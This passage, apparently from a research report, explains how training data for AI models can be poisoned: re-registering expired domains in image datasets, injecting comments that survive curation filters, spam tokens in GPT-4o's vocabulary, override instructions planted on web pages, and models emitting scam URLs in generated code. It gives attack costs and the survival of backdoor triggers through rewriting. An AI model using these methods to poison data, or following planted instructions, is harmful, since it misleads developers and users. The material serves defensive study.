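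Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They give the period as six months but also say the server ran for twelve, so the monthly average is either about 130 or about 70. Both figures are probably too low, because the count excludes users who spread a download over several machines. It also excludes anyone who downloaded only part of a list, which is how people mostly use the largest collections. For example, almost all the images in LAION-Aesthetics, a smaller set, come from LAION-2B-en.

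The count shows how many people would have received altered images, not how many models would have been trained on them. A download could have been for a large commercial model, a student project or no training at all, and the logs don't show which.

The researchers did not poison any data. The server returned a "not found" error for every image request, which download programs skip, so users received the same data as if the domains had remained unregistered. The home page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but no former owner asked for one back.

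### Has anyone done this for real?

The method is cheap and had been available for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used it. They searched for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release, using public registration records to date the changes of ownership.

CC3M was easier to check because the researchers had the original images. They compared how similar the pictures looked and found that, among domains with more than ten images in the dataset, one met both conditions. A squatter had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. When the researchers compared exact hashes instead, two more domains appeared to have been resold, but a closer check showed that their owners hadn't changed. The domains' DNS records had lapsed temporarily, and the owners had saved their images in a new format.

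The squatter's domain is a real example of an accidental split view. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after the sale could have received an advertisement paired with a caption that described something else. This is data pollution by this report's definitions, since nothing suggests that the squatter knew about the dataset.

Nobody had kept the original image files for LAION-400M, so the researchers compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an image model called CLIP produces to summarise what a picture contains. They compared embeddings from the dataset's November 2021 release with new ones computed from their own downloads in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed by this measure, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still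 belonged to their original owners or were for sale, and none appeared malicious.

This is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large and obvious attack on these two datasets by August 2022. It is weaker evidence about small attacks. The sample of a few thousand domains covered about one in a thousand of those with changed images, so it could easily have missed a buyer with a few dozen domains. In CC3M, the search skipped domains with ten images or fewer. Comparisons based on appearance can miss changes too slight for a person to see. An attack that began and ended between the researchers' downloads would not have shown up in them, and one that used a hacked site or a hijacked subdomain would not have involved a new owner. The other eight datasets were not searched in this way.

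No one appears to have published a later repeat of the measurements of expired shares or download counts, or of the search for exploitation. Carlini and colleagues did add three collections that came out in 2023, after the first version of their paper, and found that between 0.09 and 0.24 per cent of the data in them was on expired domains. The other figures describe 2022 and 2023. More of the listed domains will have expired since then, but some will have new owners, and people may download the older lists less often, so today's exposure could be higher or lower.

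### What changes for text crawls

Three of the ten datasets are collections of faces, and the other seven pair images with captions. Text corpora mostly come from snapshots such as Common Crawl, where registering a lapsed domain doesn't change the copies already stored.

The new holder's page can enter a text corpus only if a later crawl visits it, which the timing makes plausible. Common Crawl's database drops an address after the crawler has gone 13 months without coming across it, while a generic domain usually becomes available 65 to 80 days after it lapses. If a dropcatcher takes the name at once, the museum's old addresses are probably still in the database, and the domain has probably kept much of its rank. The new holder would therefore have a better chance of a visit than someone starting with an unused name. This follows from how the crawler works, but nobody has measured it on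 domains that changed hands.

An attacker who buys an expired domain has a much better chance of getting content into copies of an index dataset that lists the domain than into Common Crawl. Everyone who downloads all of LAION-400M, for example, requests every address on its list. Common Crawl samples a site's pages, so it may miss the attacker's page or request an old address where the attacker has put nothing.

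On the other hand, whoever takes over a crawled domain can write the entire page, not just replace a picture above a fixed caption. A corpus built from many crawls could also keep both the old and new pages under the same domain, even after deduplication, because a casino page, for example, shares little wording with the local history page it replaced.

Carlini and colleagues consider a general crawl harder to protect than an image list. Later downloads of an image list can be checked against the maintainer's first download. Common Crawl has no trusted original to check against and no moderator who reviews changes, and a web page may legitimately change completely between two visits.

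It is not known how much text from re-registered domains is already in Common Crawl. People re-register 65,000 domains a day, or nearly 24 million a year, and the August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million domains. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because many re-registered domains lack links, content or both. Estimating the amount would require matching dated registration records against the crawl's list of domains, which no published study seems to have done.

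## How much injected text survives extraction and filtering?

A casino page stored by Common Crawl still has to pass through a curation pipeline before a model can train on it, and most pages are filtered out. In Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models, about 15 per cent of crawled documents remained after rule-based and language filtering, before the developers removed duplicates and low-scoring pages.

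Developers choose these filters to improve a model's test scores, not to detect injected text. Penedo and colleagues, for example, compared more than 50 statistics across a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl to derive 16 candidate rules. They then trained small models on text filtered with these rules and kept the three that improved scores most.

### What each filter checks

An address blocklist bans particular domains, and often particular words in web addresses, whatever the page contains. Dolma 3 uses the blocklists from FineWeb and an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), RefinedWeb's list has about 4.6 million domains and comes from a public list originally meant for universities. About 4.5 million are adult sites, 42,000 are phishing or malware sites, and 1,365 are online casinos. A separate check searches the address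 for sexual terms.

In a trial on 832 million pages, the domain list matched 0.73 per cent. The developers inspected the domains with the most matches and removed harmless ones from the list, including news sites and blogging platforms. In Dolma 3, the address filters removed 0.9 per cent of documents, less than any rule that examines text.

A hacked government site would normally pass a domain blocklist, because nobody has a reason to list it and banning it would also remove the government's own pages. A re-registered domain passes until somebody lists it. The filter then also removes the museum's genuine pages from old crawls, because the ban applies to the domain regardless of date.

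Text extraction is meant to remove menus, footers and other boilerplate, so the position of injected text on the page affects whether it survives. Extraction could remove a block of links near the top along with the menus, but it would keep a doorway page written like an article as the main text.

Dolma 3 extracts text with a program called Resiliparse, and FineWeb uses one called Trafilatura. In a comparison for an Arabic corpus, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes Trafilatura's output as cleaner and more concise, while Resiliparse's contained boilerplate and noise. The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that when the same crawled pages went through three extractors and then identical filters, a different set of pages survived for each extractor.

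*Olmo 3* reports that rule-based filters removed most of the original documents, with limits on length removing 40 per cent, limits on symbols 22 per cent and limits on repetition 13 per cent. A doorway page made of keywords and links would probably break one of these rules, but gambling advice in ordinary paragraphs would probably pass. The pipeline also deletes stock phrases, but the developers' examples, "items in cart" and "read more", come from online shops and website menus, not casino advertisements.

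These rules mostly apply to whole documents. If someone adds a sentence about a casino to the museum's long history page, the page's statistics hardly change, so whether it passes depends mainly on the museum's own writing.

The language filter keeps a document if a classifier gives English a score of at least 0.65, a threshold FineWeb also uses. For an English corpus, this is probably the best protection against recent hacking campaigns, since much of their spam was in languages such as Japanese and Thai. Language filtering would not remove this spam from a corpus in the same language.

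Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, found a large amount of Slovak spam that had passed these filters. They gave an AI agent tools for searching the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, the multilingual version of FineWeb. A native speaker then judged samples of what it found, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which. The largest finding was a farm of 1,408,437 machine-generated pages, which made up 5.3 per cent of the Slovak documents and 12.3 per cent of their words. The native speaker judged 74 per cent of a small sample from the farm to be defective, compared with 8 per cent of the random documents. The farm was on free-hosting subdomains rather than hacked sites, so it is evidence only of what the filters let through in a smaller language.

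A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble text that the developers consider good. For Dolma 3, the good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, and the bad ones were a sample of ordinary web text. The pipeline in *DataComp-LM* (2024), which Dolma 3 largely follows, kept the top 10 per cent of documents by score. The Olmo 3 developers sorted documents into 24 topics, then discarded the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of each topic and repeated the best documents up to seven times. One of the topics is adult content, so the filter ranks a pornographic page mainly against other pornographic pages.

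A high score from a quality classifier is not evidence that a text is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this with Poison Fountain, a public service that generates readable text and code with deliberate errors. The DataComp-LM classifier scored 42.6 per cent of the service's text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages from a raw crawl. They also ran three published sets of poisoned data and clean versions of the same documents through the filters. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

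Duplicate removal came before the quality classifier in Dolma 3, and matching identical texts removed 67 per cent of the documents that had reached that point. To find near-copies, both pipelines use MinHash, a method that condenses each document's short overlapping word sequences into a set of numbers. In FineWeb's version, if two documents have a proportion s of their sequences in common, the probability that the software treats them as duplicates is

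1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance of detecting two pages as near-copies is 77 per cent when their similarity is 0.75 and 98.8 per cent when it is 0.85. Duplicate removal would therefore mostly reduce thousands of doorway pages made from one template to a single copy, but it always leaves at least one. The Olmo 3 developers split their corpus into 32 parts and searched each part separately for near-copies, so up to 32 pages from one template could remain. Posting the same comment on a thousand different articles also doesn't make those articles duplicates of one another.

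### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the combined effect of these stages. Their method, called HALFLIFE, gives the probability that text added to a web page by an outsider will end up in a training corpus. They applied it to public comments. The calculation multiplies three probabilities:

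P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it, and the text is captured if it remains after crawling and extraction.

To estimate how many pages an attacker could inject text into, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent.

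The researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on live websites. After extraction with Resiliparse, 71.9 per cent of the injected comments remained in the text. The researchers also posted comments on a private test site and confirmed that a crawler collected them.

Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. The table follows 100,000 crawled pages through the whole process, using the study's pass rates.

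| Stage | Share passing | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Injected text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The pass rates of the three filter stages multiply to 5.5 per cent. The full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or about 0.13 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the measurements in its results section support the lower figure. Graf and colleagues also included duplicate removal, which did not affect the result.

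Most of the losses at the filters had little to do with the injected text. Only 7.2 per cent of the pages passed with their original comments, compared with 5.5 per cent with injected comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant.

### What does 0.13 per cent mean?

The estimate is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. For a page with comments, the chance is about 4 per cent (0.719 × 0.055).

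To alter 0.13 per cent of a crawl, an attacker would have to post on every suitable page, which in the August 2026 crawl means about 73 million pages (3.4 per cent of 2.14 billion). A smaller attack would take far fewer attempts. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, getting n poisoned documents into a corpus takes about n/p attempts. With p at 0.13 per cent, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

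Graf and colleagues also compare the 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because 0.13 per cent is a proportion of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is a proportion of an already filtered corpus. Since most crawled pages don't reach the finished corpus, an attacker who posted on every suitable page would affect more than 0.13 per cent of it.

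Wikipedia's share also depends on the version of the corpus. It is 0.067 per cent of the full pool, but about 0.11 per cent of the documents in the mix the developers used for training. A Wikipedia document is also an entire article, while the injected comment is a few dozen words on someone else's page. The comparison is reasonable evidence that pages with comments are a large target, but it does not show how much of that target an attacker could reach.

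The 3.4 per cent may be too high, because it counts every page with comments, including pages where an outsider may be unable to post. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites have protections against bots that don't show in the stored page. In a different sample from the same crawl, they found that 23 per cent of pages with a comment system accepted comments without an account. If that proportion also held for the 3.4 per cent, the estimate for comments posted without an account would be about 0.8 per cent.

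### Advertisements and rewritten text

Outsiders can also put text on other people's websites by buying advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Of these slots, 93 per cent were empty placeholders. The study covered programmatic advertisements, which automated exchanges choose as a page loads. They appear only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens.

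Some crawlers run JavaScript, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with one that did. In 76 per cent of the slots, the advertisement loaded in a separate frame, where the crawler could not read its text. Another 6 per cent had text in the page itself, but advertisers wrote none of it. Most was links that Google displays when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

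Injected SEO spam is different because the hacked server usually sends it as part of the page. The study also did not cover sponsored articles and banners that site owners place themselves.

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues then tested this step on 257 to 310 documents for each of four kinds of poison, all from pages that had passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each document one paragraph at a time.

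Rewriting removed almost everything that looked unnatural. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and word-for-word repetitions of a question in 1.0 per cent. In a third test, the injected text paired a backdoor trigger with a harmful answer. The trigger survived in 6.7 per cent of documents, but the content of the answer survived in 70 per cent.

Ordinary claims survived much more often. Statements that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, and Graf and colleagues used this kind of claim in the paper's training experiments. When a model is instructed to paraphrase a paragraph, nothing in particular would make it remove a fluent sentence just because someone planted it there.

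### Hacked pages and re-registered domains

No published study appears to have measured how often hacked pages, or pages from re-registered domains, survive a curation pipeline. The HALFLIFE estimate can't simply be applied to them, because an intruder who controls the museum's website can replace the entire history page instead of adding a comment. Whether the page survives would then depend on what the intruder wrote. An article could have a better chance than a comment, and a list of casino links a worse one.

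The estimate also comes from simulated injections in one crawl and one English pipeline, and survival can vary widely between pipelines. When Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through their own reproductions of three pipelines, 0.1 per cent survived in DataComp-LM's, 13.0 per cent in FineWeb's and 50.8 per cent in C4's.

Zhang and colleagues also made the closest measurement on real crawled pages, using output from crawler tarpits. A tarpit traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and some site owners use one to waste AI companies' resources. Common Crawl had stored 495 different pages from one such maze in the first half of 2026. Of these pages, 3.0 per cent survived the reproduced FineWeb pipeline, 6.1 per cent survived C4's and 5.9 per cent survived DataComp-LM's. For a sample of ordinary crawled pages, most of them not in English, the rates were 8.7, 15.3 and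 0.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues checked the first of these rates, 3.0 per cent, against the released version of FineWeb. They searched two 2025 crawls in which Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze's pages and found one in the corpus, about as many as would be expected at that rate. The match is encouraging for simulations of this kind, but a single page is very little evidence.

The maze was on its developer's own site, so nobody had hacked the site or taken over its domain. The maze's text was also incoherent, unlike a well-written gambling article. FineWeb records the address and crawl time of every document it keeps, so someone with a dated list of hacked pages should be able to look them up and count how many were kept.

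## What has been found in real training data and models?

To confirm that a hacked or abandoned site had changed a model, an investigator would have to show that an outsider controlled a page when a crawler stored it, that the page stayed in the training corpus, and that the model behaves differently because of it. Researchers have found some of this evidence in real corpora and commercial models. The closest evidence concerns Chinese spam for gambling and pornography. Nearly all of this spam is data pollution, and spammers sometimes place it on other people's sites.

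### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers usually build one by running a method called byte-pair encoding on a large sample of text. The method starts with single bytes, joins the two neighbours that occur together most often into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "mus" and "eum" appear together often enough, "museum" becomes one token. A whole phrase becomes a token only if it is very common in the sample.

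OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer of 200,000 tokens. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review reported that only three were expressions people would use in everyday conversation. The rest came from gambling or pornography, and the longest, at more than ten characters, advertised free Japanese porn videos. Cai thought the English tokens looked fine. The longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

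The magazine suspected advertisements that spammers had placed on content farms, which mass-produce low-quality pages to attract search traffic, and sometimes on legitimate sites. At least five of the tokens contained the name of the porn site from the National Institutes of Health search page. Chinese users had also complained that year about such sites appearing in unrelated Google searches.

Some of the spam in the tokenizer's data therefore probably came from legitimate sites, but nobody has traced a token to a particular page. The porn site's name would also have appeared on the porn site itself. A token shows that a phrase was frequent, but not how many sites carried it or who put it there.

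The tokens are also better evidence about the tokenizer's data than about the model's. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told the magazine that developers sometimes use different data for the two. They tend to build the tokenizer early and may filter its data less. Outside experts think OpenAI's developers cleaned the Chinese data too little, but OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography* classifies the cause as unintentional, which is consistent with data pollution.

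### How many of the tokens are spam?

In *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested Poison Fountain) examined the whole Chinese vocabulary. They defined a polluted token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and sorted these tokens into five categories: adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and anomalous phrases.

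Twelve native speakers, six researchers with doctorates and six undergraduates, labelled the tokens. They could not rely on literal meaning because, for example, the words for "green grass" are also the name of a pornographic app. When in doubt, they searched Google for the exact phrase in a private browsing window. Under the instructions reproduced in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, if at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling, they labelled the token accordingly.

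Among tokens of more than two Chinese characters, the labellers marked 459 as gambling and 219 as adult content, together 40.9 per cent. The other categories brought the total to 773, or 46.6 per cent. The preprint's abstract gives a figure of more than 40 per cent for pornography and gambling, but the published paper's abstract gives "more than 23%".

The lower figure probably comes from a larger set of tokens. An appendix lists 3,920 tokens of two characters or more, of which 20.4 per cent concern pornography or gambling and 23.3 per cent are polluted in some way. Two-character tokens are more often ordinary words, so including them lowers the share. By either count, at least a fifth of the tokens concern pornography or gambling.

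Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model to apply the same labels and ran it on the vocabularies of other developers' models. It flagged 1.68 per cent of the long Chinese tokens in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 1.00 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. Even these rates look too high, because the flagged tokens include the Chinese for "sexual disease" and "play game", as well as the name of a mainstream video service. The evidence for heavy pollution is therefore strong for GPT-4o's vocabulary but weak for the others.

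OpenAI kept the vocabulary for later models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. A tokenizer is hard to change once a model has learned to use it, so poorly cleaning one sample of text can affect several generations of models.

The pollution also measurably impaired GPT-4o. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to explain Chinese tokens, it succeeded with 88.0 per cent of normal tokens and 43.7 per cent of polluted ones, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. When asked only to repeat a token, it correctly repeated 96.0 per cent of the normal ones and 54.2 per cent of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary, repeated all of them correctly.

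One possible explanation for these failures is that OpenAI removed the spam from the training data after building the tokenizer, so these tokens seldom appeared in training and GPT-4o handles them badly. Zhang and colleagues think instead that the tokens appeared in the pretraining data but not in the later stages of training. They point out that, given one polluted token, the GPT models tended to produce others, which suggests that the models had learned the phrases together. This is a reasonable argument that some spam reached the model, but they support it with examples rather than a count of how often this happens.

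### How much of the Chinese text is spam?

A vocabulary also contains some information about quantity. The tokenizer numbers its tokens in the order in which it creates them, and frequent combinations come first, so a token's number is a rough guide to its frequency. Zhang and colleagues built tokenizers from open corpora, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted a curve of the form

F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

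Here F(i) is the estimated frequency of token number i, and a and b are fitted constants. Since b is negative, the frequency falls as i rises. Upper and lower limits were also fitted around the curve.

The researchers tested whether a curve from one corpus would work on another, using the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS. For three of them, at least 96 per cent of tokens fell within the limits predicted from any other corpus, but for Dolma only 60 to 69 per cent did. The method can therefore fail on a corpus with an unusual mix of text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how unusual the mix in GPT-4o's training data is.

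Zhang and colleagues next tried the method on the Chinese part of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, where they could check the estimate. They estimated that 3.13 per cent of the text was polluted. When they counted the tokens in the corpus, they found 2.14 per cent, so the estimate was about 46 per cent too high.

The 2.14 per cent, measured in a real corpus, is the share of text made up of polluted tokens. A long article with a few casino phrases adds only those phrases to the total, so the share of pages with some spam could be considerably higher. Like the farm of Slovak pages in FineWeb2, the figure suggests that spam can make up several per cent of a language's text in an open corpus.

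The study's closest example to a hacked site is a page in mC4 from a Chinese news website, dated October 2019. Most of the text is ordinary, but the spam at the beginning and end contains the name of one lottery game 67 times. Injected SEO spam would leave this pattern in a corpus if text extraction failed to remove it. The page also shows that spam can pass through a pipeline along with genuine text.

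Zhang and colleagues did not establish who added the spam. It could have been an intruder, an owner who sold the space, or someone who took over the domain and copied old articles to make the site look respectable. The address no longer works, so the site itself can no longer be inspected.

### Estimating GPT-4o's data from outside

For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues used the name of one Japanese adult performer, which is token number 185,946. The curve gave the name's share of the Chinese training text as 0.000085 per cent. They then looked at pages in Common Crawl that contained the name and measured how much of the text on them it took up. Dividing the first figure by the second gave the share of training text on such pages:

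0.000085% ÷ share of page text taken up by the name = about 0.5%

The division implies that the name makes up roughly 1/6,000 of the text on these pages. As a check, the researchers mixed such pages into the Pile at a rate of 0.5 per cent and built a new tokenizer. The name became token number 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Noticeably different mixing rates gave different token numbers.

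This check is weaker than it appears because Zhang and colleagues describe the 0.5 per cent as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data, but they tested a share of the whole Pile, which is mostly English. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4o and its tokenizer were trained on the same data, and that the pages in Common Crawl resemble those OpenAI collected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the result without access to OpenAI's data.

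They also report that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". The two token IDs, 185,946 and 188,633, are so close that the curve should give them almost the same frequency. But the formula they cite weights each token by its length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The factor of 2.6 therefore seems to reflect mostly how much space the name takes up, not how often it occurs.

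The 0.5 per cent figure is best read as an inference that pages about one performer could make up a visible part of the Chinese data. It is not an estimate of all the spam in GPT-4o's training data, and it doesn't separate pornographic sites from hacked ones.

### Instructions to AI systems in Common Crawl

Spam reaches AI training by accident, but some web pages contain instructions written for AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, about eight in every million they searched. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of attempts to override a system's instructions, then excluded tutorials, news reports and other pages that merely discussed the subject. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches remained.

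The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by who had introduced them:

| Source | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

The classification has no category for intruders. If someone had hacked the museum's site and added an instruction to its history page, the text would have looked like the museum's own and probably been counted as the operator's. The four fifths that the researchers attribute to site operators are therefore instructions found in the sites' own content, and the researchers had not confirmed with the owners who wrote them. Still, the purposes of the instructions suggest that owners wrote many of them. Across all the sources searched, about 4,100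 instructions were meant to protect personal information or copyright, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve the reputation of a product, person or page. The largest group, almost 8,900, was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive to find out how long the instructions had been there.

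| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The researchers started with pages that had an instruction in October 2025, so the table leaves out instructions that were removed before then. When they visited live pages in January 2026 to check whether visitors could read the instructions, about a third of the instructions in visible elements were gone or at least no longer appeared. The durations also cannot be applied to hacked sites, because owners usually want to remove an intruder's instruction but have no reason to remove their own.

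The instructions were uncommon on the 10,000 highest-ranked domains, and the rate rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Most cases were on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. Sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had higher rates than sites on other subjects, even among some of the better-known sites. The study of cloaking on the 10,000 most popular sites therefore covered a part of the web where such instructions are relatively rare.

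These figures are a lower limit for the sample because the search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or in images. It also could not find any that a site showed only to particular AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google report of a 32 per cent rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, though that report gives no estimate of how common they are.

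None of this shows that any model learned from the instructions. More than half of the site operators' instructions were in server headers, and a pipeline that extracts only a page's readable text would leave those out. Khodayari and colleagues tested how the instructions affected models that were summarising a page, but did not test models trained on such pages.

### Scam addresses in generated code

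A third line of research starts with what models produce. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) asked in *Scam2Prompt* whether models would insert the addresses of scam sites into the code they write. This University of Toronto team is separate from the Chen and colleagues who studied cloaking.

The researchers began with two industry blocklists of scam addresses, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries. Many of the sites had disappeared, so they could read only 28,570 pages. For each page, they told a language model to write programming requests that suited the page's content and were specific enough to lead a model to it. This produced about 265,000 requests. They gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, then checked every web address in the resulting code with three commercial detection services. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

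The four models produced just over a million programs, and about 44,000 of them (4.24 per cent on average) contained a flagged address. The rate ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 per cent, depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code.

An ordinary programmer would not see this rate, because every request came from a scam page. Some requests contained the scam site's address, which a model could copy. Of the 3,150 requests for which all four models produced a flagged address, 1,991 included a known scam address or domain and 1,159 did not.

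From these, Chen and colleagues assembled a benchmark for testing newer models. They took all 1,159 requests without an address and a random 400 with one. Three reviewers then removed any that a developer would not plausibly ask a model to turn into code, which left 1,377. Seven models released in 2025 gave these results:

| Model | Malicious programs, as share of all requests | Requests refused | Malicious share of completed programs |
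|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Every request in the benchmark had already caused four earlier models to produce a flagged address, so high rates were to be expected. Chen and colleagues describe it as a stress test and warn against reading the results as rates for normal use. The benchmark does show that the problem carried over to newer models from several companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low rate is due in large part to its refusals. Among the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between its rate and GPT-5's was not statistically significant.

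The rates were much the same on the 1,035 benchmark requests that contained no scam address, ranging from 13.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48.8 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1. The models supplied the addresses themselves in these cases, so copying from the request does not explain the results either.

General safety filters caught little of the malicious code. Chen and colleagues tested one that detected at most 0.7 per cent of the malicious code from any model. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address reduced its rate of malicious code on the benchmark from 50.0 to 29.4 per cent.

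### Did the scam addresses come from training data?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models absorbed the addresses from contaminated training data. Their main evidence is that all four models in the first experiment produced addresses on the same 2,029 flagged domains, although three different companies had trained them. They attribute this overlap to the companies all drawing training data from the public web.

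Training data could plausibly explain many of the addresses, but the overlap between models is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because all four received the same requests and some of those contained the domain. A request without an address could apparently still name the scam service, and a model might guess a likely domain from that name. The models agreed less on complete addresses, with only 1,119 produced by all four, which would be expected if they often made up the part after the domain name.

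A flagged address may also have been harmless when the model learned it. Chen and colleagues note that a detection service may flag a legitimate site that hackers took over and the owner later recovered. Similarly, a model could have learned the address of a respectable service before its domain expired and went to a scammer. In that case the training data would have been accurate, and the harm would come from the model still treating the domain as trustworthy. The study doesn't measure how many of the addresses belong to hacked or re-registered sites.

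The blocklists mainly lead to scammers' own pages, and the case that prompted the research also involved material that scammers had published themselves. In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a program to trade cryptocurrency. The code sent the private key of his digital wallet to a fraudulent service, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Security experts found that the scammers had spread documentation for the service across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, which developers use and trust. The scammers posted it through ordinary publishing channels and, as far as the account shows, did not need to hack anything.

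This case is closer to deliberate poisoning than the gambling spam is. Chen and colleagues believe that the scammers wanted both developers and AI systems to find their documentation, but it could have deceived developers even if language models did not exist. The case would involve altered training data only if ChatGPT reproduced the address from its training rather than finding it through a web search, and their account doesn't establish which happened.

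### Why a confirmed case is hard to find, or to rule out

None of these studies identifies a production model that changed because of a hacked or re-registered site. The ChatGPT case has a documented victim, but the scammers used their own accounts on public platforms. GPT-4o's vocabulary shows a lasting effect of spam, but not which sites the spam came from. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues searched image datasets and found an advertisement in CC3M from a squatter on a re-registered domain. This shows a change in the data but not in any model.

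This is weak evidence that no such model exists, because outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models for suspicious pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to infer what the data contained from a model's vocabulary, a method that works only for phrases frequent enough to become tokens. A few hundred pages planted for a particular purpose would leave no trace in the vocabulary.

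Researchers can search an open corpus such as FineWeb for suspicious text, but the corpus alone does not show who wrote it. To establish that an intruder did, they also need evidence about the site on the date of the crawl, such as an incident report, a server log or a change in the domain's registration. Many owners never discover a break-in, and those who do may simply restore the site. The site may also be gone by the time someone finds the page in a corpus, as with the Chinese news website in mC4.

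Ordinary tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor unless the testers happen to use its trigger. An unwanted claim or address in the model's output is easier to notice, but many training pages may have contained it. To show that one hacked page made the difference, researchers would ideally retrain the model without that page and compare the two versions. This is rarely affordable for a large commercial model and impossible for anyone who lacks its training data.

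## How much poisoned material does it take to change a model?

Researchers measure the effect of poisoned material on smaller models that they can train themselves. They add a known amount of poisoned material to clean training data, train a model on the mixture, and compare that model with one trained on the clean data alone.

In all the experiments described here, the researchers put the poison directly into their own training data. It did not have to reach a crawler through a website or get past a curation pipeline. The results therefore measure what poison does once it is in a corpus, not how likely it is to get there through somebody else's website. Graf and colleagues put that chance at about 0.13 per cent for comments on the pages of a crawl.

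### A thousand replaced images

Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling cheap expired domains would be enough to change an image model. They trained an open version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, on LAION-400M. In one test, they tried to make the model misclassify a particular picture. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that uses CLIP to judge pictures, and in another test they tried to make this filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe.

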